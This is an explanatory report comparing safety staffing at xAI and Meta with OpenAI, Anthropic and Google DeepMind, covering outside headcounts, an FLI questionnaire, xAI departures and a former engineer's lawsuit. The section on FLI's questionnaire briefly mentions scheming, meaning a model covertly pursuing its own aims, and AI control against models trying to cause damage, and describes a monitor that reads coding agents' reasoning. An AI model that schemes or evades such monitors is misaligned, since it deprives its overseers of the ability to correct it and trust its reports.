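# Safety staffing at xAI and Meta compared with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

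## The five developers and what counts as safety staff

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are frontier developers, which means they train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These models can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Each developer employs safety staff, people whose main job is to reduce the harm such models may do. The size of this staff is one of the few outward signs of how much a developer spends on the risks of its models. No developer publishes an audited count, so outsiders have to rely on staff lists, company statements, former employees' accounts, published research and grades from outside bodies. What counts as safety work varies between these sources.

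### The developers

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It has trained large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text by predicting what comes next, since 2018, and brought them to the public with ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation, and Microsoft is a large minority shareholder. OpenAI's current models are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, whose launch Keverenge (2026) reported in mid-November 2026 in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as its frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work.

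Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 and released their first Claude model in March 2023. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its investors include Amazon and Google. It recommends Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, for most ordinary work. It introduced two higher-tier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), anyone can use Fable, but only users verified by Anthropic can use Mythos, which has specialised cybersecurity and biomedical uses.

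Google DeepMind is the oldest of the five developers, counting from DeepMind's founding in London in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023. Both had trained large language models before the merger. The combined laboratory, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has released the Gemini models since December 2023. Gemini 4 Argon was the Gemini model that rivals used for comparison in October 2026.

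Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a listed company in which Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. It opened its research laboratory FAIR (originally Facebook AI Research) in 2013, led by Yann LeCun, and FAIR published freely, as a university department would. In 2023 Meta set up a separate generative AI group to turn research into products. That group took over the Llama models, which FAIR researchers had started. Meta let others download the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many users, and within months Zuckerberg put the company's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta announced the new organisation's first model in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026.

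Meta then released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026, calling them its most capable models in the research post *Muse Wonder* (2026). Three days later it released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run. The small, cheap Muse Ember completed the family on 9 November, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

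xAI is the youngest. Musk started it in 2023, after he had publicly disowned OpenAI, and Beltran (2023), in *xAI org chart*, found that he had drawn its engineers from rivals such as Google and Microsoft. The first version of its chatbot, Grok, appeared in November of that year. In March 2025 xAI merged with X, the social network that used to be Twitter, and in February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business. SpaceX renamed it SpaceXAI in July. In October Musk changed the name again, to SpaceXSI, because President Trump wanted people to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence"; The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence* gives the sequence. The old name has outlived both changes in ordinary use. Grok 4.8, the next model in the line, was still in reported beta testing at the end of November, according to Big Hat Group's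 *xAI Weekly* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter.

### Two senses of "new entrant"

Writers on AI often group xAI and Meta together as new entrants. The term may mean a company that was founded recently or one of any age that has only recently reached the frontier.

xAI qualifies on both counts. It had no laboratory, no models and no safety team before 2023, and whatever safety staff it has, it chose to hire from nothing. (The people themselves were hardly novices: most of the early engineers on Beltran's chart had worked at Google, DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft.) Whether it has quite arrived at the frontier is open to argument. Musk himself said in November 2026 that Grok 4.8 would be "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, though he expected Grok 5 to overtake it within two or three months.

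Meta is a new entrant only in the second sense, and only loosely. It has run an AI laboratory since 2013 and released large language models since at least 2022, and its largest Llama models of 2024 were already close to the best of their day. But the organisation that builds the models is new. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta dates the overhaul of its AI work to fourteen months earlier, which means August 2025, and describes the period since as going from "rebuilding our foundations to pushing the frontier".

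Test scores confirm that Meta had come back. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines benchmark results into one number, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had 53, as Hindustan Times reported in *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. The scores predate GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's November models, so they show only where Meta stood that month.

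xAI started with nothing and was in a hurry, so the question is what it built. Meta already had researchers, review procedures and a large operation for policing its social networks, and the report has to establish what happened to these resources when the company rebuilt its AI work around a new laboratory.

### Five kinds of safety work

Five sorts of job turn up in counts of safety staff.

- **Technical safety research** is research on keeping models controllable and on detecting dangerous behaviour. It includes alignment, the effort to make a model pursue what its developers intend, and interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.
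- **Dangerous-capability evaluation** tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. It belongs to technical safety research in the wide sense, but developers often give it to a separate team, and some counts leave it out.
- **Product safety** deals with the harms of released products. Its staff train models to refuse certain requests, build filters for what goes in and comes out, and watch for abuse.
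- **Information security** keeps outsiders from stealing a model's weights and, increasingly, keeps a model under test inside its test environment.
- **Policy and governance** staff write the company's rules for risky models, check that colleagues follow them, and deal with regulators.

People disagree about which of these roles count as safety staff. One sensible test is whether a company that cared about safety only for legal and commercial reasons would still employ the person. Such a company would certainly hire security engineers, because its model weights are very valuable. It would also hire some product safety staff. When people used Grok to flood X with sexual images of others without their consent, governments around the world took notice, and xAI changed the chatbot to block such images, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *X-odus*. A company could make that change without much concern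 for long-term safety. It might also hire governance staff, who may spend much of their time on lobbying. By this test, technical safety research and dangerous-capability evaluation are the best evidence of voluntary investment, which is why critics tend to count only the staff who do that work.

The test is far from perfect. Alignment research can earn back its cost, because a model that does what its users want is a better product. Security is as much a matter of safety as anything on the list, because a developer's other safeguards no longer apply once a model is stolen. Companies' own terms add to the confusion. Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date", but the training it described at the launch was largely for product safety, to make the model protect private information and refuse harmful requests.

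### Ten people, counted five ways

Suppose a developer has ten people in its safety department. Two work on alignment and interpretability, one on dangerous-capability evaluations, four on product safety, two on information security and one on policy. Nine do this work full time. The tenth, a member of the product safety group, spends two days a week training the model to refuse harmful requests and three days improving its coding ability.

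That last person's safety work can be measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one full-time job's worth of work, so two days out of five is 0.4 FTE. The same person counts as one on a staff list and as zero in a count of people whose *main* job is safety.

| Work that counts as safety | Names on the staff list | People whose main job it is | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability only | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
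| The above and dangerous-capability evaluation | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| The above and product safety | 7 | 6 | 6.4 |
| The above and information security | 9 | 8 | 8.4 |
| The above and policy and governance | 10 | 9 | 9.4 |

A critic could report that this developer has two safety researchers, the developer could reply that its safety department has ten people, and both would be correct. A comparison between two companies means little unless both figures come from the same row and column.

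Calculating safety staff as a share of all staff also requires choosing which total to divide by. If the ten people belong to a laboratory of 200 inside a company of 2,000, they make up 5% of the laboratory but 0.5% of the company. For Anthropic, the laboratory and the company are nearly the same. Meta's laboratory is a small part of a very large advertising business. The total for xAI is even harder to define because SpaceX has folded it into a unit that also includes X and a coding-tool company, formerly Cursor, as The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* describes. According to Musk, engineers from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, have contributed to the software behind Grok 4.8, and there is no obvious rule for whether to count them as xAI staff.

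Job titles only partly show who works on safety. Beltran's chart of xAI in November 2023 names fifteen people. Six of them are listed as some variant of "member of technical staff", a title that the industry gives to almost anyone who writes code or runs experiments. The only entry that mentions safety is for Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The chart doesn't show whether any of the others did safety work.

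### Safety frameworks and model reports

Two kinds of document also record the work of safety staff. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Some frameworks contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards are inadequate. A model report, also called a system card or model card, describes the safety tests the developer ran on a particular model and should show how the model compares with the thresholds in the framework.

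Meta's policy is the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In the model card for Muse Wonder, Meta assessed the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and the loss of human control over AI systems. It could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reached the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. This means the tests failed to exclude dangerous help, which is a weaker claim than finding that the model gives it. With protections in place, Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower in all three areas. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports these results, which are Meta's own judgements.

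Several kinds of staff must have worked on this. Some ran the evaluations and others built the protections, both under a policy that set thresholds. The results don't show how many people were involved. Comparing developers on launch day can also mislead. When Meta launched the model, it promised that a full report with additional safety evaluations would be available "soon", so a launch-day comparison would have missed material that Meta planned to publish.

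The same documents matter more when a developer releases a model's weights, because it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still add a filter after release. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason and stated that the model had passed release criteria derived from the framework.

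### What a headcount leaves out

Even a perfect count of safety staff would not show how much they achieve. Fifty safety researchers who cannot delay a release may prevent less harm than five who can. Experiments on large models also need computing power, so a big team with few chips will spend much of its time waiting, or will study small models and hope that the findings carry over. A team with both authority and chips may still make no progress, because some of the problems are hard.

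xAI gives an instance of how little an organisation chart can settle about authority. Until he left in February 2026, the co-founder Jimmy Ba led both research and safety there. One could take this as a sign that safety had a voice at the very top of the company. One could equally suspect that safety got whatever hours were left over from building Grok. The reporting line is the same in both cases, and only evidence about decisions, such as a postponed release or a warning that managers overruled, would tell them apart.

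Headcounts are most informative when they are very small. A count of thirty evaluators doesn't show whether they do their work well, but a developer that employs no evaluators and hires no outside body to test its models has no results to compare with the thresholds in its own framework.

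## How many people: outside counts and the companies' own answers

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column that Mint reprinted, gave a total of 373 people who work full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The four companies have an estimated 11,000 employees or more between them. The count does not include Meta.

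### How Glass.ai counted

Olson had asked the companies for their own numbers. When they declined, she went to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work.

Glass.ai defined safety work broadly. It looked for people who align models with human values, keep the systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. That covers technical safety research, information security and product safety, so the 373 isn't comparable to a count of alignment researchers.

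The firm also counted individuals generously, including people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", safety "fellows" on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Bug hunters are not usually employees, so they may be included in the 373 but not in the 11,000. But a crawler cannot find a researcher who has no public profile, or whose profile doesn't mention safety, and Olson concedes that Glass.ai probably missed relevant staff at every company.

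The 373 safety staff Glass.ai counted make up 3.4% of the 11,000 employees at these companies. If the true number were twice as high, at 746, the share would be 6.8%. Even if Glass.ai missed two out of every three safety staff, the true number would be 1,119, or 10.2% of employees.

Nobody has established what share of staff should work on safety, so it is unclear whether 3.4% is too little. Olson likens the investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful. But her evidence is about headcount, and the safety share of spending could be well above or below 3.4%, depending on how much computing power the safety researchers get. She also mentions that a core team of about a dozen, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, to show that the publicity was out of proportion to the staffing. That work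 won a Nobel Prize, however, which is a reason not to judge a research effort by its size.

### What the companies replied

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. A Google DeepMind spokeswoman spoke of "an extensive team contributing to it across the company". Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people reduce risks from advanced AI as their day job. xAI did not answer her emails.

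Two months later, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Musk's court case against Altman that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). His definition was also broad, and included the staff who build guardrails, those who write the specification for how the models should behave, and several teams that conduct investigations.

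Kolter's figure allows a rough check on Glass.ai's. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 from the total leaves 254 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. If 200 of those were at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would have had only 54 between them. That is possible but hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's "extensive team", and the likelier explanation is that Glass.ai missed a large part of OpenAI's safety staff. However, Kolter was testifying in a case in which a large number helped OpenAI, and the company may have hired more people between the two counts. Still, this evidence suggests that 3.4% is probably too low, and about 7% is quite possible.

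The check provides almost no information about xAI. Olson's column gives no figure for the company, and one can't be inferred from the total, because the difference between three safety staff at xAI and thirty would be only 27 people, or 7% of the 373. The 3.4% is an average dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI, not an estimate for xAI.

### Numbers for xAI and Meta

The most specific number for xAI comes from people with inside knowledge of the company. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation, that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. They were responsible for preventing major harms, such as a user building a cyberweapon with Grok. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of members.

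Two people gave the reporters this figure, and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment. The figure is also narrow, since it leaves out the senior leaders who, according to the same investigation, oversaw product safety and model behaviour at xAI, as well as X's own safety teams. On Glass.ai's wider definition, xAI would certainly have had more than three safety staff. But the comparison with "dozens" is between teams with similar duties, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain the gap. A company with three safety staff would need fewer than ninety employees to reach the 3.4% average, and xAI's human data team alone oversaw hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's outputs to improve them.

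The number has probably changed since. In early December 2025, three of the senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. After the scandal over Grok's sexual images in January 2026, xAI tried to recruit more people to its AI safety team and advertised new safety roles. One was for an engineer to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. This comparison classes that work as product safety, so a dozen such hires would improve xAI's position in Glass.ai's count without adding to its technical safety research. xAI has not published how many people it hired.

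X's own staff complicate any total for the merged business. Wayt's *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk’s Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* reports that more than 100 engineers built X's systems against spam, influence campaigns and illegal content before Musk bought the company in 2022. Fewer than 20 were left by the time X laid off half of those who remained. These engineers policed a social network, so a count of frontier-model safety staff should leave them out. But the cuts are still relevant to safety at the merged business, because Grok's images spread through X and the layoffs reflected Musk's wish to replace much of X's engineering with xAI's systems.

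Meta's safety staff are even harder to count by this method, and Glass.ai did not include the company. A LinkedIn search for safety staff at Meta would return many people who moderate Facebook and Instagram or build tools for moderators, and public profiles often don't show whether someone has ever worked on a Muse model. A crude crawl could easily show Meta with more safety staff than any of the other companies.

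Other outside trackers of the AI workforce provide little of the missing data. The research organisation Epoch AI archives job postings daily, but only for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its page *Leading AI companies*. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the number of technical safety staff across the whole field at 604 full-time equivalents, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader of the analysis objected that it made no sense to include Google DeepMind but leave out other frontier companies such as xAI, though the reader called xAI's safety staff "admittedly more minimal".

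That count is useful mainly for showing how much the totals depend on who counts as safety staff. It covers teams that work full time on technical safety research and puts OpenAI at 15 people, while Kolter puts it at about 200. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 remained of some 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, which is close to the lower figure. OpenAI may well have grown since then, but growth is unlikely to explain most of a thirteenfold difference. The figure of two or three people at xAI is also a narrow count.

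| Developer | Figure | Who gave it | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together | 373 | Glass.ai, for Olson, March 2026 | Alignment, security and product safety, including some temporary staff and outsiders |
| Anthropic | 119 | Glass.ai, for Olson, March 2026 | The same |
| OpenAI | About 200 | Kolter, in court, May 2026 | Guardrails, evaluations, alignment, model policy, investigations |
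| OpenAI | 15 FTEs | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical safety research |
| Google DeepMind | 30 FTEs | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical safety research |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | Two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues | The AI safety team, for most of 2025 |
| Meta | No figure | | |

### The question FLI asked

The obvious remedy is to ask every company the same question, with the same definition. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has done this. It grades AI companies on safety twice a year and sends them a questionnaire beforehand. The questionnaire for the July 2026 edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), includes a question for companies that have teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research".

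FLI spelled out what it meant by this. Its examples include dangerous-capability evaluation, interpretability, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise models that may know more than they do) and AI control (ways to prevent damage even by a model that is trying to cause it). It asked each company for three items:

- the name of each team;
- the team's mission, with a clear separation between immediate product safety and forward-looking research;
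- the approximate number of technical FTEs, counting researchers and research engineers once each, under their primary team.

Honest answers to the questionnaire would have resolved most of the problems with Glass.ai's count by separating product safety from research, excluding policy staff and bug hunters, and preventing a company from counting the same person in two teams. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the questionnaire, but xAI did not.

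| Company | Teams it named | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several teams under the heads of Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | Not given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | No answer appears | Not given |
| Meta | A preparedness, red teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | Not given |
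| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |
| xAI | Did not return the questionnaire | Not given |

FLI asked about teams that mainly do research. Only Z.ai gave a number, but the company described its Safety Center's mission as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules) and building safety filters. The published answers therefore contain no headcount for technical safety research at any company.

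OpenAI is unlikely to have left out its staff numbers for lack of space or effort. Elsewhere in the same questionnaire it wrote several paragraphs on how it responds to incidents, and it volunteered figures on its grants for research on AI and mental health, which had a budget of $2 million and had drawn more than 1,000 applications. A company may have respectable reasons to keep staff numbers private, such as rivals trying to hire the same people. It may also fear that a small number would embarrass it, or that a large one would become a benchmark for later cuts. The answers don't show which of these reasons mattered most.

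The names give some information about each company's work. OpenAI's list includes interpretability, monitoring models' written reasoning, work against scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) and an effort to automate alignment research. Anthropic's covers a similar range. Meta's list is shorter and includes no interpretability team. One of its teams combines preparedness (usually testing for dangerous capabilities), red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment. These differences are weak evidence of staffing because a team may consist of two people, OpenAI listed projects as well as subteams, and a company can lengthen its list by dividing the same staff into more teams.

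Even so, Meta identified teams with relevant duties and referred the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to a published safety report on Muse Spark, so outsiders can at least look for those teams' work. For xAI, there is no list of teams or headcount. FLI found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company and advised it to build a substantial one. This doesn't prove that xAI has no team, since the company supplied nothing and FLI had to rely on public material. But FLI collected evidence until 3 June 2026, some months after xAI began its recruitment drive, and whatever xAI had built by then had left little public trace.

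A year earlier, in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had directed its staffing advice at a different company, telling OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". Its recommendations to xAI included more risk assessment and a stronger safety framework. OpenAI's decline was visible because it had lost a team that people outside the company knew about, whereas xAI had no such team to lose. Criticism of this kind tends to fall on companies that once built a safety team, which matters when comparing the volume of complaints about each developer.

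### "Everyone's job is safety"

The Glass.ai count and FLI's question are both based on the assumption that safety work happens in identifiable jobs, which Musk rejects. After a run of departures from xAI drew attention to its safety staff, he responded that "everyone's job is safety". The same staff list could fit both his statement and a former employee's description, repeated by The Decoder, of "zero safety whatsoever in the company".

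Musk's argument has some merit. If a company has 1,000 engineers and no safety team, and each engineer spends one hour of a forty-hour week making the model safer, their safety work equals that of 25 full-time employees. A count of people whose main job is safety would still put the company at zero, below a rival with a three-person safety team that everyone ignores. The engineers who train a model also know it best and can fix a problem before anyone builds a product on it. A separate department may not hear of the problem until the release date is set, and its existence may encourage everyone else to stop thinking about safety.

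Having employees do safety work alongside their other duties also has drawbacks. Some of the work takes specialist knowledge and sustained time. An engineer cannot work out in one hour a week whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and interpretability research is a full-time job. People responsible for a product's growth also have a reason to underestimate its risks, which is why many industries have someone other than the builder inspect the work. And when a deadline approaches, safety work that is nobody's main job is the easiest to drop. This arrangement might work well for small, frequent decisions about a model's behaviour but badly for rare, severe dangers.

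Anthropic makes a similar-sounding but different claim. It told Olson that safety was embedded across its key teams and "not siloed into one function", but in the same reply it complained that 119 understated the number of people whose *day job* is reducing risk. So Anthropic accepts counting people whose main job is safety, but disputes the result. It also has named research teams in addition to its embedded staff, whereas Musk offers embedded work in place of a team. Anthropic could prove its point by publishing a headcount, while Musk would need to show how engineers with other jobs spend their time.

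OpenAI has used the argument as well. In court, Kolter had to explain what happened to two teams OpenAI had dissolved: the superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and the AGI readiness team. He said that other teams were doing some of that research. Here the embedding followed the closure of dedicated teams, which raises the question of how much of the research continues. If a company moves twenty researchers into five product teams, it can truthfully say that their work continues, but a year later most of them may be writing product code.

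A company can say that safety work is embedded across its teams even if it does none. But real safety work leaves evidence, even without a dedicated department. Engineers would have safety tasks in their job descriptions and reviews. Staff would know where to take a warning, and some warnings would change a product. The company would be able to name particular safeguards and the people who maintain them.

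OpenAI told FLI about one such safeguard, a monitoring system that runs on all its standard internal deployments of coding agents (AI programs that write and run software on their own). The system reads each agent's full history, including its reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's intent or break the company's security rules. This is OpenAI's own account, and the number of people behind the system is unknown, but it is a specific claim about safety inside ordinary engineering work that an auditor could verify. Anthropic's constitution, the long set of moral guidelines for Claude, is another example of work that a headcount doesn't capture. It guides how Claude behaves, so it has much more effect than its main author's single FTE would suggest, although Olson cites the fact that one person wrote most of it as a sign of thin investment.

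The evidence about xAI in 2025 suggests that safety was not everyone's job there. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety teams at X had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with their concerns. If everyone had been responsible for safety, anyone at xAI could have taken a warning. The same safety teams repeatedly told managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and in December the company gave every account holder on X the ability to edit images with AI.

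A change in xAI's instructions to its own staff is even stronger evidence, because it shows safety work embedded in other jobs and then removed. xAI at first advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material when they reviewed data, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 the rule had changed. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nude images of people was fine, and another employee's team regularly trained Grok's audio recognition on sexually explicit conversations. A headcount before and after would not have shown this change, because no safety team had to shrink for it to happen.

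*Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly that the company neglected safety, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present the issue to its leaders. If his account is true, he treated safety as part of his job as an engineer and lost the job over it, but so far it is only one side's claim.

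Most of this testimony comes from former employees, some of them anonymous, and it concerns sexual content more than weapons or loss of control. By June 2026, FLI had found little sign that xAI handled those other risks better. It judged that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its own danger thresholds to a decision about release. A company that leaves safety to everyone particularly needs such a procedure, because it has no separate team to object when an evaluation goes badly. xAI's later recruitment also fits poorly with Musk's remark, since after the image scandal the company sought people whose main job would be safety.

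Anthropic's record is better but incomplete. Its named teams publish research that others can read, which lends some support to its claim that it has more safety staff who are less visible. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". His letter doesn't show how many people work on safety at Anthropic, but it does suggest that even a company with a large safety staff and a shared commitment to safety can give in to commercial pressure. Olson in March and FLI a few months later each invited Anthropic to replace the count of 119 with a better one, and it gave neither of them a figure.

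## xAI: departures, staff accounts and a lawsuit

What outsiders know about the history of xAI's safety staff comes from farewell posts, press reports, one lawsuit and the company's job adverts.

### Who was responsible for safety

The earliest name is Dan Hendrycks, the outside adviser on the November 2023 staff chart. An adviser can warn a company about its plans, but employees have to run the tests and train the model.

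At xAI, safety came under Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who also led research. *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, a January 2026 CNN article by Gold, names three other people who held senior posts with safety duties by late 2025. Vincent Stark ran product safety, Norman Mu headed a team for safety in post-training and reasoning, and Alex Chen handled the post-training that shaped Grok's personality and behaviour. In post-training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and teach it how to answer and what to refuse.

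Mu's team is probably the one that Siddiqui and colleagues' sources said had two or three members for most of 2025. It's unclear whether that number includes Mu. In his farewell post, he credited the team with xAI's first official risk management framework, first model cards and first rounds of safety training. That is a lot of work for three people, and a company needs to do this kind of work before it can publish anything about safety. Mu didn't mention interpretability or other long-term research.

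| Person | Role at xAI | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Outside safety adviser in 2023 | Not known |
| Jimmy Ba | Co-founder in charge of research and safety | February 2026 |
| Norman Mu | Head of the post-training and reasoning safety team | Announced in December 2025 |
| Vincent Stark | Head of product safety | Announced in December 2025 |
| Alex Chen | Head of post-training for personality and behaviour | Announced in December 2025 |
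| Devin Kim | Head of research tooling, with no safety title | September 2025 |

Kim belongs in the table because of his lawsuit, in which he says that he pressed for safety measures from outside the safety team.

### The departures

Stark, Mu and Chen announced their departures on X around the time of a tense meeting. A source with knowledge of xAI told Gold that Musk had gathered staff from several teams and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, and that he had complained of "over-censoring" for a long time. Gold doesn't claim that the meeting was the reason for the departures.

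Ba left on 10 February 2026, a day after another co-founder, Tony Wu. In his announcement he thanked Musk and said he would stay close "as a friend of the team". Nolan counted at least six other researchers who had left within a few weeks, and by then half of the twelve founders had gone. Toby Pohlen left in March, weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, xAI's project to build an agent that can do office work. Fortune (2026) counted about a dozen recent departures among senior engineers. By May, more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the merger with SpaceX, at least 11 of them for Meta, according to press reports summarised in Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026).

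xAI was losing people of every kind, including the leaders of its coding and voice work, so the safety staff may not have left for reasons specific to safety. Several of those who left in February said they wanted to start companies, and the merger had given employees with shares the means to do so. But the same rate of loss does more damage to a very small team than to a large one. A team of three that loses its head loses a third of its staff and probably most of its experience.

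Musk described the February departures as part of a reorganisation that "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He also told staff that some employees suit the early stage of a company better than later stages. xAI would now have four areas: the main Grok model and its voice product, coding, Imagine, and Macrohard. Musk said at a meeting that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

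The organisation chart that Musk shared showed no safety team, but a chart of product areas can easily leave out a small team that serves all of them. Musk's chart does show that safety was not one of the four areas around which he organised the company, though one of its founders had still held the safety job a week earlier.

His explanation may well be true of many who left, but it is hard to test because he didn't say whom he had asked to go. It doesn't cover Stark, Mu and Chen, who announced their exits two months before the reorganisation. It also contradicts the critics less directly than the news coverage suggested, because a manager who reorganises a company for speed could easily decide to do without the people whose job is to slow a release down.

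### The Verge's two sources

The harshest descriptions of safety at xAI are in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), which The Verge published on 13 February. Field spoke to two former employees, who both asked for anonymity.

The first, who had left earlier in 2026 and feared retaliation, said that many colleagues were disillusioned with the company's focus on sexual content and its disregard for safety. He told Field that "safety is a dead org at xAI." He said the company had let the safety team go and that almost no safety review of the models remained apart from basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images.

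The second had left before the February restructuring. He made the remark about "zero safety whatsoever", and he said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship. He also said that engineers put changes straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them.

The first of these two people was still at xAI for at least part of the time after Stark, Mu and Chen announced their exits, so he could see whether anyone had taken over their work. He also said that staff settled many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. If that is right, even an engineer with no connection to safety could have noticed whether anyone asked for a review before a release. He couldn't have known much about what happened after he left, so his "dead org" remark describes the company around the turn of the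 year. xAI began recruiting for its safety team after the image scandal of January.

Field doesn't say which month the second source left or what job either man did. The second source's claim of "zero safety" can't be literally true, because the first source mentioned filters and Mu's team had produced model cards and safety training. The remark that *for a long time* there was no human review implies that xAI later introduced some. "Zero safety" makes more sense as an angry summary than as a description of the staff list.

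Accounts also conflict on how the team ended. Field's source said that xAI let its members go, whereas CNN and the Washington Post reported that three leaders announced their own departures. Both versions can be right, since people who lose their jobs often present it as their own decision, and the source may have meant more junior staff. The difference hardly affects the number of safety staff, but it matters a good deal for judging xAI's intentions, because the company would have chosen to dismiss the team but may not have wanted its members to resign.

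Futurism and The Decoder repeated the accounts of Field's two witnesses without adding any of their own. Futurism attributed the accounts to "several former staffers", and The Decoder ran them under the headline *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*, although neither founder had given safety as his reason. The CNN and Washington Post investigations may also share sources with Field's, because an unhappy former employee can talk to more than one reporter. Still, all three reported that the team was small, that its leaders had gone and that Musk disliked restrictions on Grok. xAI has not supplied a name or a number to rebut any of this, and CNN's questions got an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies".

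### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim has made his complaints under his own name. He joined xAI in 2024 as one of the first members of its post-training team and later led research tooling, the software that other researchers use to develop Grok. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County Superior Court, according to the law-firm page *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. SpaceX was due to sell its shares to the public three days later.

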